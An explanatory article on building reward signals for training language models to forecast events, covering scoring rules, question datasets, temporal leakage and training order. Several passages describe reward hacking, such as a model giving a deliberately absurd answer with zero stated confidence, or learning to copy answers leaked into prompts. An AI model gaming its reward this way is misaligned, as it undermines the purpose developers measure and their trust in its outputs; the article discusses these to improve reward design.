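# Designing reward signals from prediction outcomes in training machine learning models

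## What it means to train a model on the outcomes of its predictions

In outcome-based training, a machine learning model makes a prediction, and the developers wait for the outcome or look it up if the event has already happened. A formula then scores the prediction against the outcome to give a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most recent work of this kind uses large language models, which write out some reasoning and end with a probability. Researchers train them to forecast elections, football matches or court rulings, and to state how sure they are of their answers to factual or mathematical questions.

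### One question through one training step

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe that the AI company published for users of its training service, uses questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. One prompt, dated 8 July 2025, is about a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid. It contains summaries of six background articles and the rules for resolving the question, but not the market price. The model has to give the probability of a Real Madrid win as a number between 0 and 1. The market closed the next day and the question resolved NO, so the outcome is 0.

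Suppose the model writes its reasoning, about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) in this recipe, and then reports a probability of 0.8 that Real Madrid will win. The Brier score is the squared difference between report and outcome, here (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Had Real Madrid won, it would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, so a reward has to flip the sign. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative Brier score, which would give −0.64. In the Thinking Machines recipe, a constant answer of 0.5 earns 0.75, which is consistent with a reward of one minus the Brier score, or 0.36 for this response. Adding one does not change which reports training favours.

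The recipe samples 32 responses to the same prompt. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ in their reasoning and in their final number. Each response, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A rollout that ended at 0.3 would receive a reward of 0.91.

A policy-gradient method turns these rewards into new weights ("policy" is the field's word for the model under training). For each rollout it computes the direction in which a small change of the weights would make that exact text more probable, and it moves the weights along that direction in proportion to the reward minus a baseline:

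change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × ∇ log P(rollout | prompt)

If the baseline is the average reward of the 32 rollouts and falls between 0.36 and 0.91, the update makes the rollout that ended at 0.3 more likely and the one that ended at 0.8 less likely. It applies the same multiplier to all the text the model wrote in a rollout, whether a shrewd remark about the Paris team's form or a sentence of padding. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, points out that the reward may arrive only after thousands of tokens, with no indication of how each one contributed. If the model also runs searches, the update includes its queries, but *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on questions that are still open, leaves out the search results because the model did not write them.

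Each training step in the recipe uses 16 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts. Over 128 steps, the average reward on later, unseen questions rose from 0.7998 to 0.8294. Always answering with the base rate, the share of training questions that resolved YES, would have given an average reward of 0.7709. This single run is modest evidence that the model learned something that applies to new events, because the validation set had only 256 questions and progress was uneven (the average reward was 0.8071 at step 96).

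### How a reward differs from a correct answer

The reward is a number in the training code. It is not part of the model's input when the model answers, and it affects the model only by changing the weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same cycle for chatbots, in which the policy generates text, a scorer grades it, and an optimizer takes gradient steps. A chatbot's grade comes from a second model that stands in for human judgement, while a prediction's grade comes from a formula that compares the prediction with what happened.

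Supervised learning, by contrast, starts from examples labelled with the right output, and the algorithm raises the probability of that output. A reward is a score for whatever output the model produced. Course notes from the Gureckis Lab call this evaluative feedback, which signals whether behaviour was good or bad without specifying what to do instead. The advantage is that nobody has to write down the ideal reasoning about a football match.

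Forecasting may not need reinforcement learning, since the outcome of a yes/no event can score every report the model might have made. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes this argument for models that directly output probabilities over a fixed list of options. Suppose such a model samples option *a* with probability p_a and receives the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option was right and 0 otherwise. The expected update is the sum over options of p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a. Because p_a ∇log p_a equals ∇p_a, this sum is half the negative gradient of the Brier score summed over the options. Sampling only adds noise to a gradient that one could compute directly. On this view, reinforcement learning is the right tool when only the outcome of the chosen action is observed. For example, routing a message to one unit shows whether that unit was the right one, but not which other unit would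 have been right.

A language model that reasons before it answers is a different case, because it samples text before giving a probability. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their reward, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, matches ordinary likelihood training in expectation. They need reinforcement learning to assign credit to the reasoning. They also describe an intermediate method from earlier work. Researchers sampled many pairs of reasoning and forecast, used the outcomes to select those that scored well, and fine-tuned a model on these as if they were correct answers.

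### Why there is no correct forecast to copy

Levy asks what the training target should be when a model predicts whether a fair die will show a six. The target could be the probability, 1/6, but for most real events nobody ever observes the probability. It could instead be the result, 1 or 0, but a model fine-tuned to write the result would write 1 or 0, perhaps in the right proportions, and never a probability such as 0.17.

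Scoring the report against the result avoids this, but a single result can move the model in the wrong direction. If the die shows a six, the correct report of 1/6 gets a Brier score of 0.69, while an overconfident report of 1 gets a perfect 0. A training step based on that roll moves the model away from the correct report. Over many rolls, the report of 1/6 averages 0.14, a report of 0 averages 0.17 and a report of 1 averages 0.83. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that no other report scores as well on average as the true probability. With enough rolls, the training steps therefore move the model toward the true probability overall.

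The probability of a football result, unlike that of a die roll, depends on what the forecaster knows. Levy separates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no information would remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing things one could have found out. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to training by comparing three forecasts: the best possible given everything published by the forecast date, the best possible given only what the model found and read, and the one the model reports. The first two differ by an evidence gap, and the last two by a reporting gap. The paper proves that the expected loss against an ideal forecaster is the sum of these gaps, provided that no information about the outcome has leaked into the model's material. Nobody can observe either ideal forecast, but the reward needs only the reported forecast and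 the outcome, and it still favours closing both gaps. However, one cannot tell from a low score whether the model searched badly or judged badly.

### Calibration and telling events apart

No single outcome can show that a forecast of 0.8 was wrong, so forecasts have to be checked in bulk. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way and found that rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more. Rain tended to be more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the forecasts were overconfident.

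Calibration alone is easy to get. In Brier's worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts would have lacked discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and this forecaster would have scored 0.21, worse than the 0.095 for the forecasts actually issued. (Both figures are half of those Brier printed, because he counted the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately.)

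Confidence scores for a language model's answers can be fairly well calibrated yet discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of attaching a confidence to a model's answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. It measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. It measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state had a fairly good ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The average probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer had the best AUROC in the comparison, 0.72, but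 a poor ECE of 0.36. Someone who knows how these probabilities map to observed frequencies can rescale them to correct the calibration, but rescaling can't fix the classifier's poor discrimination.

### Forecasting an event and stating confidence in an answer

Damani and colleagues worked with questions that already have answers, such as those in HotpotQA, rather than with forecasts. A model's answer is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it, so its objective probability of being right is 0 or 1. The researchers note that a model with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain about it. The same scoring rules apply without change if an outcome of 1 means that the answer was right rather than that the event happened.

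Forecasting an event still differs greatly in practice from stating confidence in an answer. A script can check an answer in milliseconds, whereas an election forecast may take a year to resolve. More important for the reward, the answering model chooses the answer it is scored on, while the forecaster does not choose the event. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model can get the maximum of 0 by giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.6 gets −0.24 on average. Some tasks combine forecasting and answering. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak et al., 2025) trains a model to give a free-form answer and a confidence for open questions about future events, and rewards correctness in addition to the Brier score. The outcome can also be a measurement instead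 of a news event. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how much faster a rewritten piece of graphics-processor code will run, which is then measured on the device.

The absurd answer with zero confidence is a case of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. This can happen without any intent, because if some rollouts happen to use the trick and score well, the policy gradient makes them more common. Training can also degrade qualities that the reward does not measure. When Turtel and colleagues (2025) scored only the final probability, some of the reasoning became a mixture of Chinese and English or broken sentences, and they had to add penalties for gibberish.

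### From rain forecasts to reinforcement learning

Brier described much the same problem among human forecasters. He wrote that under the verification schemes of his day, a forecaster could find it easier to analyse the score than the weather, and would end up "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed a score under which forecasters would do best by reporting an unbiased probability, and the US Weather Bureau tried it on experimental six-hour rain forecasts.

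Reinforcement learning for language models developed using a cruder signal. In mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Levy dates the first large documented successes to two papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in 2024 and 2025. A 1/0 reward trains accuracy but not confidence, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. In the HotpotQA experiment, this reward produced a model that was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, about what the model would have if it claimed near-certainty on every answer.

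In 2025 several groups applied the method to uncertain outcomes. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) proposed that the next step after mathematics and code should be questions whose answers are checkable but random, such as the results of biological experiments. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions with the negative Brier reward. The combined forecast of seven samples from their best version scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, against 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price scored 0.151, better than any of the models. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote that the smaller model's result suggests, but does not establish, that reward design can partly make up for model size. By contrast, the models Levy trained on final outcomes settled on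 answering 50% to everything, though he later wrote that his update rule had weakened those experiments.

Work in 2026 has mostly expanded the training loop. The forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, which brought it marginally above the leading general models it was compared with (Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*). Training raised its score by 7 points on the Metaculus forecasting platform's scale when the model was given prepared research and modelling tools, and by 3 points without them. Ye and colleagues included the search for evidence in training. On questions with several possible outcomes, their model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771.

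### What the designer has to decide

Every number in the Real Madrid example depends on choices its builders made. They picked the question, the rule that settles it and the date after which no information may enter the prompt. They could have waited for open questions to resolve, as *FutureWorld* does, but they replayed past ones. Replaying is much faster, but the result may already be in the model's training data. They scored the prediction with squared error, whereas *Future-as-Label* uses a logarithmic score. If the question had called for a free-form answer, they would also have had to decide how much weight to give correctness relative to confidence.

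Even when the scoring rule is sound, what the designer subtracts from the reward before updating the weights, and whether the designer then rescales it, can change the probabilities the model learns to report. The designer also has to choose a reward for responses without a readable number. *FutureWorld* and Turtel and colleagues (2025) both use −1, the worst possible reward. If it were −0.25, a failure to answer would outscore the report of 0.8 on Real Madrid, and training would produce more failures. Finally, the designer has to hold out some questions from a later period for testing, because the average training reward can rise without the forecasts getting better.

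## Building questions whose outcomes can be scored

The question about Real Madrid came from a prediction market, whose operators had already written it, set the rule for settling it and recorded the result. Few events come with such a question, so developers who want tens of thousands of training examples usually have to write their own. They pick an event, such as a parliamentary vote, and write a question and a resolution rule. The rule specifies the source used to settle the question, the deadline and the accepted form of the answer. Developers then set a forecast date, hide from the model everything published after that date, and store the outcome where only the training code can read it.

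*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines three dates that matter when building these questions. The forecast date, which the paper calls the question date, is the last day whose information the model may use. The resolution date is the day the outcome becomes known. The knowledge cutoff is the latest date covered by the model's original training text. A question calls for forecasting only if it resolves after both the forecast date and the cutoff. If it resolves before the cutoff, the model may remember the result, in which case training on the question improves neither searching nor reasoning.

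### The OpenForesight pipeline

Chandak and colleagues describe a fully automated version of this procedure in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They built their dataset, OpenForesight, from 248,321 English-language news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, about three quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. One language model read each article and wrote up to three questions, each with a background note, a resolution rule and an answer copied word for word from the article. One question, for example, was who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The official announcement settles it, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A second language model then checked and edited the questions.

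| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write up to three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Keep only valid questions | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove wording that reveals the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Keep events resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

A valid question had to be forward-looking, be based entirely on its article, and have a definite answer by the article's publication date. Most rejected questions failed because the article did not clearly support the answer. Keeping one question per article made the set more varied.

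The next filter dealt with questions that revealed their answers. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions to the question-writing model had forbidden this. The second model either replaced the revealing phrases with generic ones or rejected the question. This fixed about 90% of the cases, and an exact text search removed the rest. The team then removed questions with numeric answers, which cut the set by more than half even though the specification had already ruled out such answers. Of the remaining answers, about 45% were people's names and 20% were places. The date filter dropped events from 2023 because the Qwen3 models the team trained usually treat 2024 as the future.

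To check the questions, the OpenForesight team gave each one to another model along with its source article, and the model answered 95% correctly. Producing the training set cost about $2,200.

The answers to some training questions may still have been public before the supposed resolution date, because newspapers sometimes report an event weeks after it happened. For the test set, the team used a model with web search to find the earliest date each answer was known, then dropped questions that had resolved before May 2025. The team did not do this for the training set because of the cost. The model being trained saw only articles from at least a month before the resolution date, which protects against short reporting delays but not long ones.

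### Training on questions that give the answer away

The team tested its filters by training the same 8-billion-parameter model three times with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, while training on 30,000 questions with the giveaway wording removed improved them. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter gave the highest accuracy and the best Brier score of the three runs, in a third of the training steps.

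Performance probably fell because training rewarded copying. If the prompt contains the answer, a rollout that copies it earns a high reward whatever its reasoning, and the policy gradient makes copying more common. Copying can't help with real questions about the future, because their prompts contain no answer. The researchers first offered such shortcuts only as a possible explanation, but *Curating the Future*, the later conference version, presents them as the cause. The experiment shows that performance fell, but not what the model had learned. The validation set was also small (207 questions from one newspaper), and the fully filtered questions all came from Forbes, so their source may have contributed to their advantage.

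A text search misses some hints. One of the paper's examples concerns who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitor programme. The question's background note mentions that the US Secretary of State issues such directives. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, whose name was in the retrieved articles. At a later checkpoint it answered Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, and its explanation referred to the office named in the background note. The researchers list this as a case of the model going from incorrect to correct, but the model got the correct answer from a hint in the question.

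A more general check is to train a simple classifier on the wording of the questions alone. If it predicts outcomes much better than the base rate, the wording reveals information about the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that even weak classifiers scored above 80% on one set of yes/no questions that other researchers had generated from news.

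### Why a yes/no question often rewards bad reasoning

OpenForesight uses questions with free-form answers because a model can easily get a yes/no question right for the wrong reasons. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer to a yes/no question 65% of the time, and a coin flip does so 50% of the time. Sound reasoning is then only 1.3 times as likely as the coin flip to produce a right answer. If a free-form question has twenty plausible answers, and sound reasoning finds the right one 30% of the time against 5% for a random pick, the ratio is six. Rewarding a right answer to the free-form question is therefore much more likely to reinforce sound reasoning.

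The problem remains when a model is scored on a probability instead of a plain yes or no. As with the die roll, an overconfident report can score better on a single result, and the update then reinforces the reasoning behind it. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of a home win. In 60% of such matches, a rollout that relies on an irrelevant remark and reports 0.95 will outscore a careful one that reports 0.6. The overconfident rollout does worse on average, but that difference only shows reliably over a large number of questions. Lee and colleagues call this the simple reward structure problem, in which a model can collect more reward by moving its forecast toward 0% or 100%, whether or not it has found evidence for doing so.

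Yes/no questions are still useful if people will ask the finished model yes/no questions. The OpenForesight team compared training on 20,000 free-form questions, on 20,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold, and on 10,000 of each. Free-form training raised accuracy on free-form questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, and yes/no training brought only minimal gains there. But free-form training alone did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from the Metaculus platform, while both sets that included yes/no questions did. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the Manifold questions went back five years and the model may have remembered many of the outcomes. The final training run combined OpenForesight with about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. (How to reward a free-form answer is a separate problem, covered in a later section.)

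### Markets, news and live questions

Prediction markets supply questions that people cared enough about to write carefully and bet on. But the number of questions is small, and their topics reflect the interests of the markets' users. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket is heavy on sport and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym that day. US politics is over-represented in general. A model trained on such a set may become good at predicting only the topics that are common in it.

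Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could extract hundreds of thousands of questions or more from public databases of economic or health statistics. However, economic indicators tend to rise and fall together, so thousands of questions from one boom contain much less information than the same number of independent questions, and what a model learns from them may not hold in a recession.

Questions written from news articles cover more subjects and can have free-form answers, but the writer already knows what happened. News outlets report events that occurred and rarely mention unremarkable things that did not, so the questions can be ones nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimate, while calling the judgement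 subjective, that over 90% of the dataset it came from is too specific in this way. Reasonable questions can also be left out. If a company closes early in the year, few later articles will prompt anyone to write a question about its third-quarter revenue, even though that would have been a reasonable thing to forecast.

One remedy is to write the question without access to the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues froze a news collection at the forecast date and generated questions from it alone. A separate model then settled the questions using later sources. It had no access to the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but do not favour any particular way of forecasting. The researchers discarded questions that the model could not settle with confidence, leaving 5,120 for training. This filtering may bring back some of the bias if events that never happened get less news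 coverage.

Live questions are written before their outcomes exist. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave web-searching language models 2,500 news articles and company reports as starting points in autumn 2025. The models produced 14,073 questions due to resolve by the end of the year. Other models then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a model could settle it later. Keeping only questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499. In January 2026, three copies of a model looked up the outcomes, and a different model broke ties.

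A human expert checked 100 of these outcomes and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and the other two questions should have been void because the official source for each had not published the data. From this, the researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions should be void (with a margin of error from 1% to 8%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. About 29% of the questions resolved YES, so a forecaster who knew nothing about the events and always predicted 29% would get a Brier score of 0.21. The team built the set to evaluate forecasters rather than train them, and waiting months for rewards makes training harder.

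### Leakage through search

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so most training runs use past events, and the developer has to reconstruct what was known on the forecast date. Search engines' date filters can let later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

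The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. When the model saw only pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as the 0.244 it scored without search. When it saw only pages with strong or complete leaks, it scored 0.108. A few leaky pages can therefore make a model look much more skilled than it is, though this experiment probably overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions known to leak and left out the harmless pages that would normally dilute the leaks.

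Web pages updated after a question's cutoff can reveal later events. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in 2021, Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article on the same subject didn't reveal later events in its own text, but its list of related stories included a launch in December 2023. The best safeguard is to use saved copies of pages. OpenForesight draws on monthly news archives, and FutureSearch, the company behind Bosse's live questions, captures 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question at the time of the forecast.

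Information can also leak through pages with wrong dates. El Lahib and colleagues found a page with a "last updated" date of 2020 whose text mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Filtering by the stated date can't catch this, so a person or a model has to read the text. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to flag questions whose news stories contained facts from after the forecast date, though they describe this step only for their test set. *Future-as-Label* excludes articles with missing or ambiguous dates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, a model that looks for leaks, date limits on its other data tools, and a block on web pages that settle the question, such as the prediction market's own page.

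Paleka and colleagues point out that deleting leaky pages can also remove evidence for the wrong answer that a page contained before its update. A forecaster at the time would have read that evidence and might have been misled, but the model in the backtest never receives it.

Search ranking can leak information about the future even when every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Using saved pages does not prevent this if a current search engine ranks them. Ranking by plain word matching, or with a model older than the forecast date, guards against the leak but gives poorer search results. OpenForesight still carries some of this risk because it searches its archive with a Qwen3-generation model, released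 in 2025, after most of the training events.

### Leakage through selection

The choice of questions can reveal outcomes too. Suppose a developer in 2024 collects resolved questions, including one about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The question could have resolved by 2024 only if the answer was YES, so a model that knows roughly when the developer built the dataset can answer it without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in the dataset containing this example had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another dataset were trivial for a similar reason.

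One recommended check is to keep only questions whose answer would be known by the time of collection, whichever way they turned out. In practice, this means selecting questions by their scheduled closing date rather than by whether they have resolved. Turtel and colleagues (2025) did this for their test questions.

### What the model already knows

Even with clean questions and clean search results, the model's weights may contain the outcome. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and a cutoff doesn't guarantee that the training data contains no later text. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023, but gave the correct date, 15 November, once its instructions stated a November cutoff. This suggests, but doesn't prove,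 that the model was trained on later text, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible meeting.

The safest check is to use only events after the model's release, since its weights normally do not change after that. Some datasets described as clean do not meet this standard. Turtel and colleagues state in *Future-as-Label* that all their training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. Their forecast dates run from July 2024 to January 2025, with horizons of at most several weeks. But their model, Qwen3-32B, was released in April 2025, and the Qwen3 family has no official cutoff. The earliest test questions, from February 2025, also predate the release.

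A statistical check is also possible. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a comparison based on how far a model beats the human crowd. For each question, let P be the model's forecast, P₀ the crowd's forecast and Y the outcome. The model's improvement is

s = (P₀ − Y)² − (P − Y)²

An audit can check for leakage by splitting the questions into an earlier and a later half by resolution date, then subtracting the model's average improvement over the crowd on the later half from that on the earlier half. A positive difference suggests leakage, because the model may have read about the earlier events. Comparing with the crowd adjusts for some periods being harder to predict than others, but the model could still do better on the earlier questions because they happened to suit it.

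A strict cutoff rule leaves few questions to train on, and each newer model makes more of the existing ones unusable. To make older events usable, Lee and colleagues suggest choosing facts that models recall poorly, such as which of two research ideas performed better on a benchmark. They also suggest inventing news articles in which an event turned out the opposite way, so that memory gives the wrong answer and the model has to rely on the articles. They say it is an open question whether training on poorly recalled facts improves general forecasting.

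### Using each question once, in date order

Training also puts outcomes into the weights. The first time a question comes up, the model forecasts before any update based on the result. By the second time, the first update has already pushed it toward what happened. If training repeats a question K times, the total Brier loss is K(r − y)², where r is the forecast and y is the outcome, and this is lowest when r equals y. So although the Brier score rewards honest probabilities over many different questions, on one repeated question it rewards a forecast of 0 or 1, which a model can learn by memorizing the result without reasoning any better.

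Turtel and colleagues (2025) used each question once, in chronological order. They report that further passes led to severe overfitting, as the model "learns the future". The order matters because the outcome of one question can hint at the outcome of another. If a model first trains on who won an election and then gets a question about who will win the primaries, it has a strong hint from the earlier update.

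Training on questions in date order only partly keeps later news out of a model's forecasts. Suppose the questions are sorted by when they resolve. The model trains on a question that resolves on 10 February before one that has a forecast date of 1 January and resolves on 1 March. When it makes the 1 January forecast, its weights already reflect February's news. Paleka and colleagues say that sorting by date only teaches a model to predict over shorter horizons. They would prefer a method that penalizes memorization, but do not offer one.

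It is also unclear how much the order of training questions matters. The OpenForesight team found no notable difference between date order and random order, and its final run still improved forecasts on later events after five passes over shuffled data. Free-form answers may be harder to memorize than a yes or no, or it may have helped that each of the 52,183 questions came from a different article, but neither team ran an experiment to separate these explanations.

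## Choosing the scoring rule

Once a question has resolved, the developer needs a formula, called a scoring rule, to turn the model's report and the outcome into a reward. Several rules that look sensible train a model to exaggerate. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report earns the highest reward on average. There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, so the developer still has to choose among them.

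### What makes a rule proper

Let p be the probability of the event, r the report and y the outcome, and let S(r, y) be the reward. A model that reports r earns, on average,

S(r; p) = p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0)

The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(r; p) for every p and every r, so no report scores higher on average than the true probability. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = p. Training needs a strictly proper rule. A constant reward of 1, for example, is proper because every report gets the same score, but the model learns nothing from it. Much of the recent literature, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), treats S as a loss, which reverses the inequality.

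For the Brier score, the proof takes one derivative. The expected loss of a report r is

L(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

The derivative of L(r) is 2(r − p), which is zero only at r = p. The second derivative is 2, so this point is a minimum. Completing the square gives L(r) = (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the loss added by reporting something other than p, and the second is the loss that remains even when r = p.

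The table shows the expected loss under four rules when an event has a 70% chance of happening. The log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The spherical score is that probability divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The table shows one minus the spherical score, so that lower is better in every column.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical | Absolute error |
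|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first three rules favour the honest report of 0.7, but absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, favours a report of 1. Its expected value here is 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls as the report r rises, so a model trained to minimise it would learn to claim certainty about anything more likely than not. One minus the absolute error is the probability the model gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this reward the linear score and warn that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

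### One curve for each rule

Each proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function, a curve that bends upward like a bowl. The statistician Leonard Savage described this in 1971 for a finite list of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to outcomes of almost any kind.

On a graph of expected reward against the true probability p, each fixed report r gives a straight line from S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. The highest expected reward available at each p is the upper boundary of all these lines, which is always convex. The rule is proper if the line for each report r touches this boundary at p = r.

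A designer can therefore build a rule by starting from the curve. Choose a convex function G, draw the tangent at r, and read off its height at both edges:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

For the negative Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At r = 0.9 the curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so the tangent there reaches −0.01 at p = 1 and −0.81 at p = 0. These are the two possible rewards for a report of 0.9. At p = 0.7 the tangent is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.04.

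If the curve has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share one tangent and get the same reward. This happens with a rule that gives a reward of 1 when the outcome the model rated more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. Its curve is a V, so reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same reward. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and a model trained on it would learn to pick the more likely outcome without learning its probability.

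### Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores compared

The three strictly proper rules in the table differ first in how bad a reward can get. The negative Brier score lies between −1 and 0, and the spherical score between 0 and 1. The log score has no lower limit. A report of exactly 0 for an event that happens earns minus infinity, and a model that writes its probability as text can easily write 0. (When a model also chooses the answer it is scored on, a proper rule alone can make a deliberately wrong answer pay, which the next section takes up.)

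The log score gives errors about rare events much more weight than the Brier score does. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and the model reports 0.1%. This error adds 0.00008 to the Brier penalty on average, exactly as much as reporting 49.1% when the true chance is 50%. The first error adds 0.014 to the average log penalty and the second adds 0.00016, so the penalty for the rare-event error is nearly 90 times as large.

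A 1989 result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains the difference in terms of decisions. A farmer might cover a crop whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%, while someone with less to lose waits until it exceeds 50%. Under mild conditions, any proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted total of the losses that a forecast would cause at every threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The spherical score gives the 1% threshold only about a third of the weight of the 50% threshold, so it is most sensitive in the middle of the range.

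A developer can choose these weights to suit how the forecasts will be used. If a forecast flood risk of 5% will trigger an evacuation, a rule with most of its weight near 5% penalizes errors there most heavily. The rule stays strictly proper as long as every part of the range has some weight.

The rules also differ in how much the reward varies by luck. For an honest report, the standard deviation of the reward is

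√(p(1 − p)) × |S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)|

The second factor is |2p − 1| for the Brier score, which is at most 1. For the log score it is the absolute value of the log-odds, |ln(p/(1 − p))|, which grows without limit as p nears 0 or 1. As p goes from 0.7 to 0.99, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.18 to 0.10 for the Brier score and from 0.24 to 0.10 for the spherical score, but rises from 0.39 to 0.46 for the log score.

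The scoring rule affects policy-gradient training directly, because the size of each update depends on how far apart the rollouts' rewards are. Suppose two rollouts report 0.01 and 0.05 for an event that then happens. Their log rewards differ by 1.61, which is 21 times the difference between reports of 0.50 and 0.54. Under the Brier score, the first difference is only twice the second. A single event that happens after being forecast as unlikely can therefore dominate a batch under the log score, which may be why Mantic found that the Brier score trained more stably.

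### Flooring and clipping the log score

Developers who want to use the log score can cap its penalty. The simplest way is to set a floor, such as treating any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. Ye and colleagues prove that the floored rule is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a 0.0005 chance of happening. If it happens, reports of 0.0005 and 0 receive the same penalty. If it doesn't, a report of 0 earns the maximum reward of ln 1 = 0, while the honest report earns slightly less. Reporting 0 therefore scores better on average.

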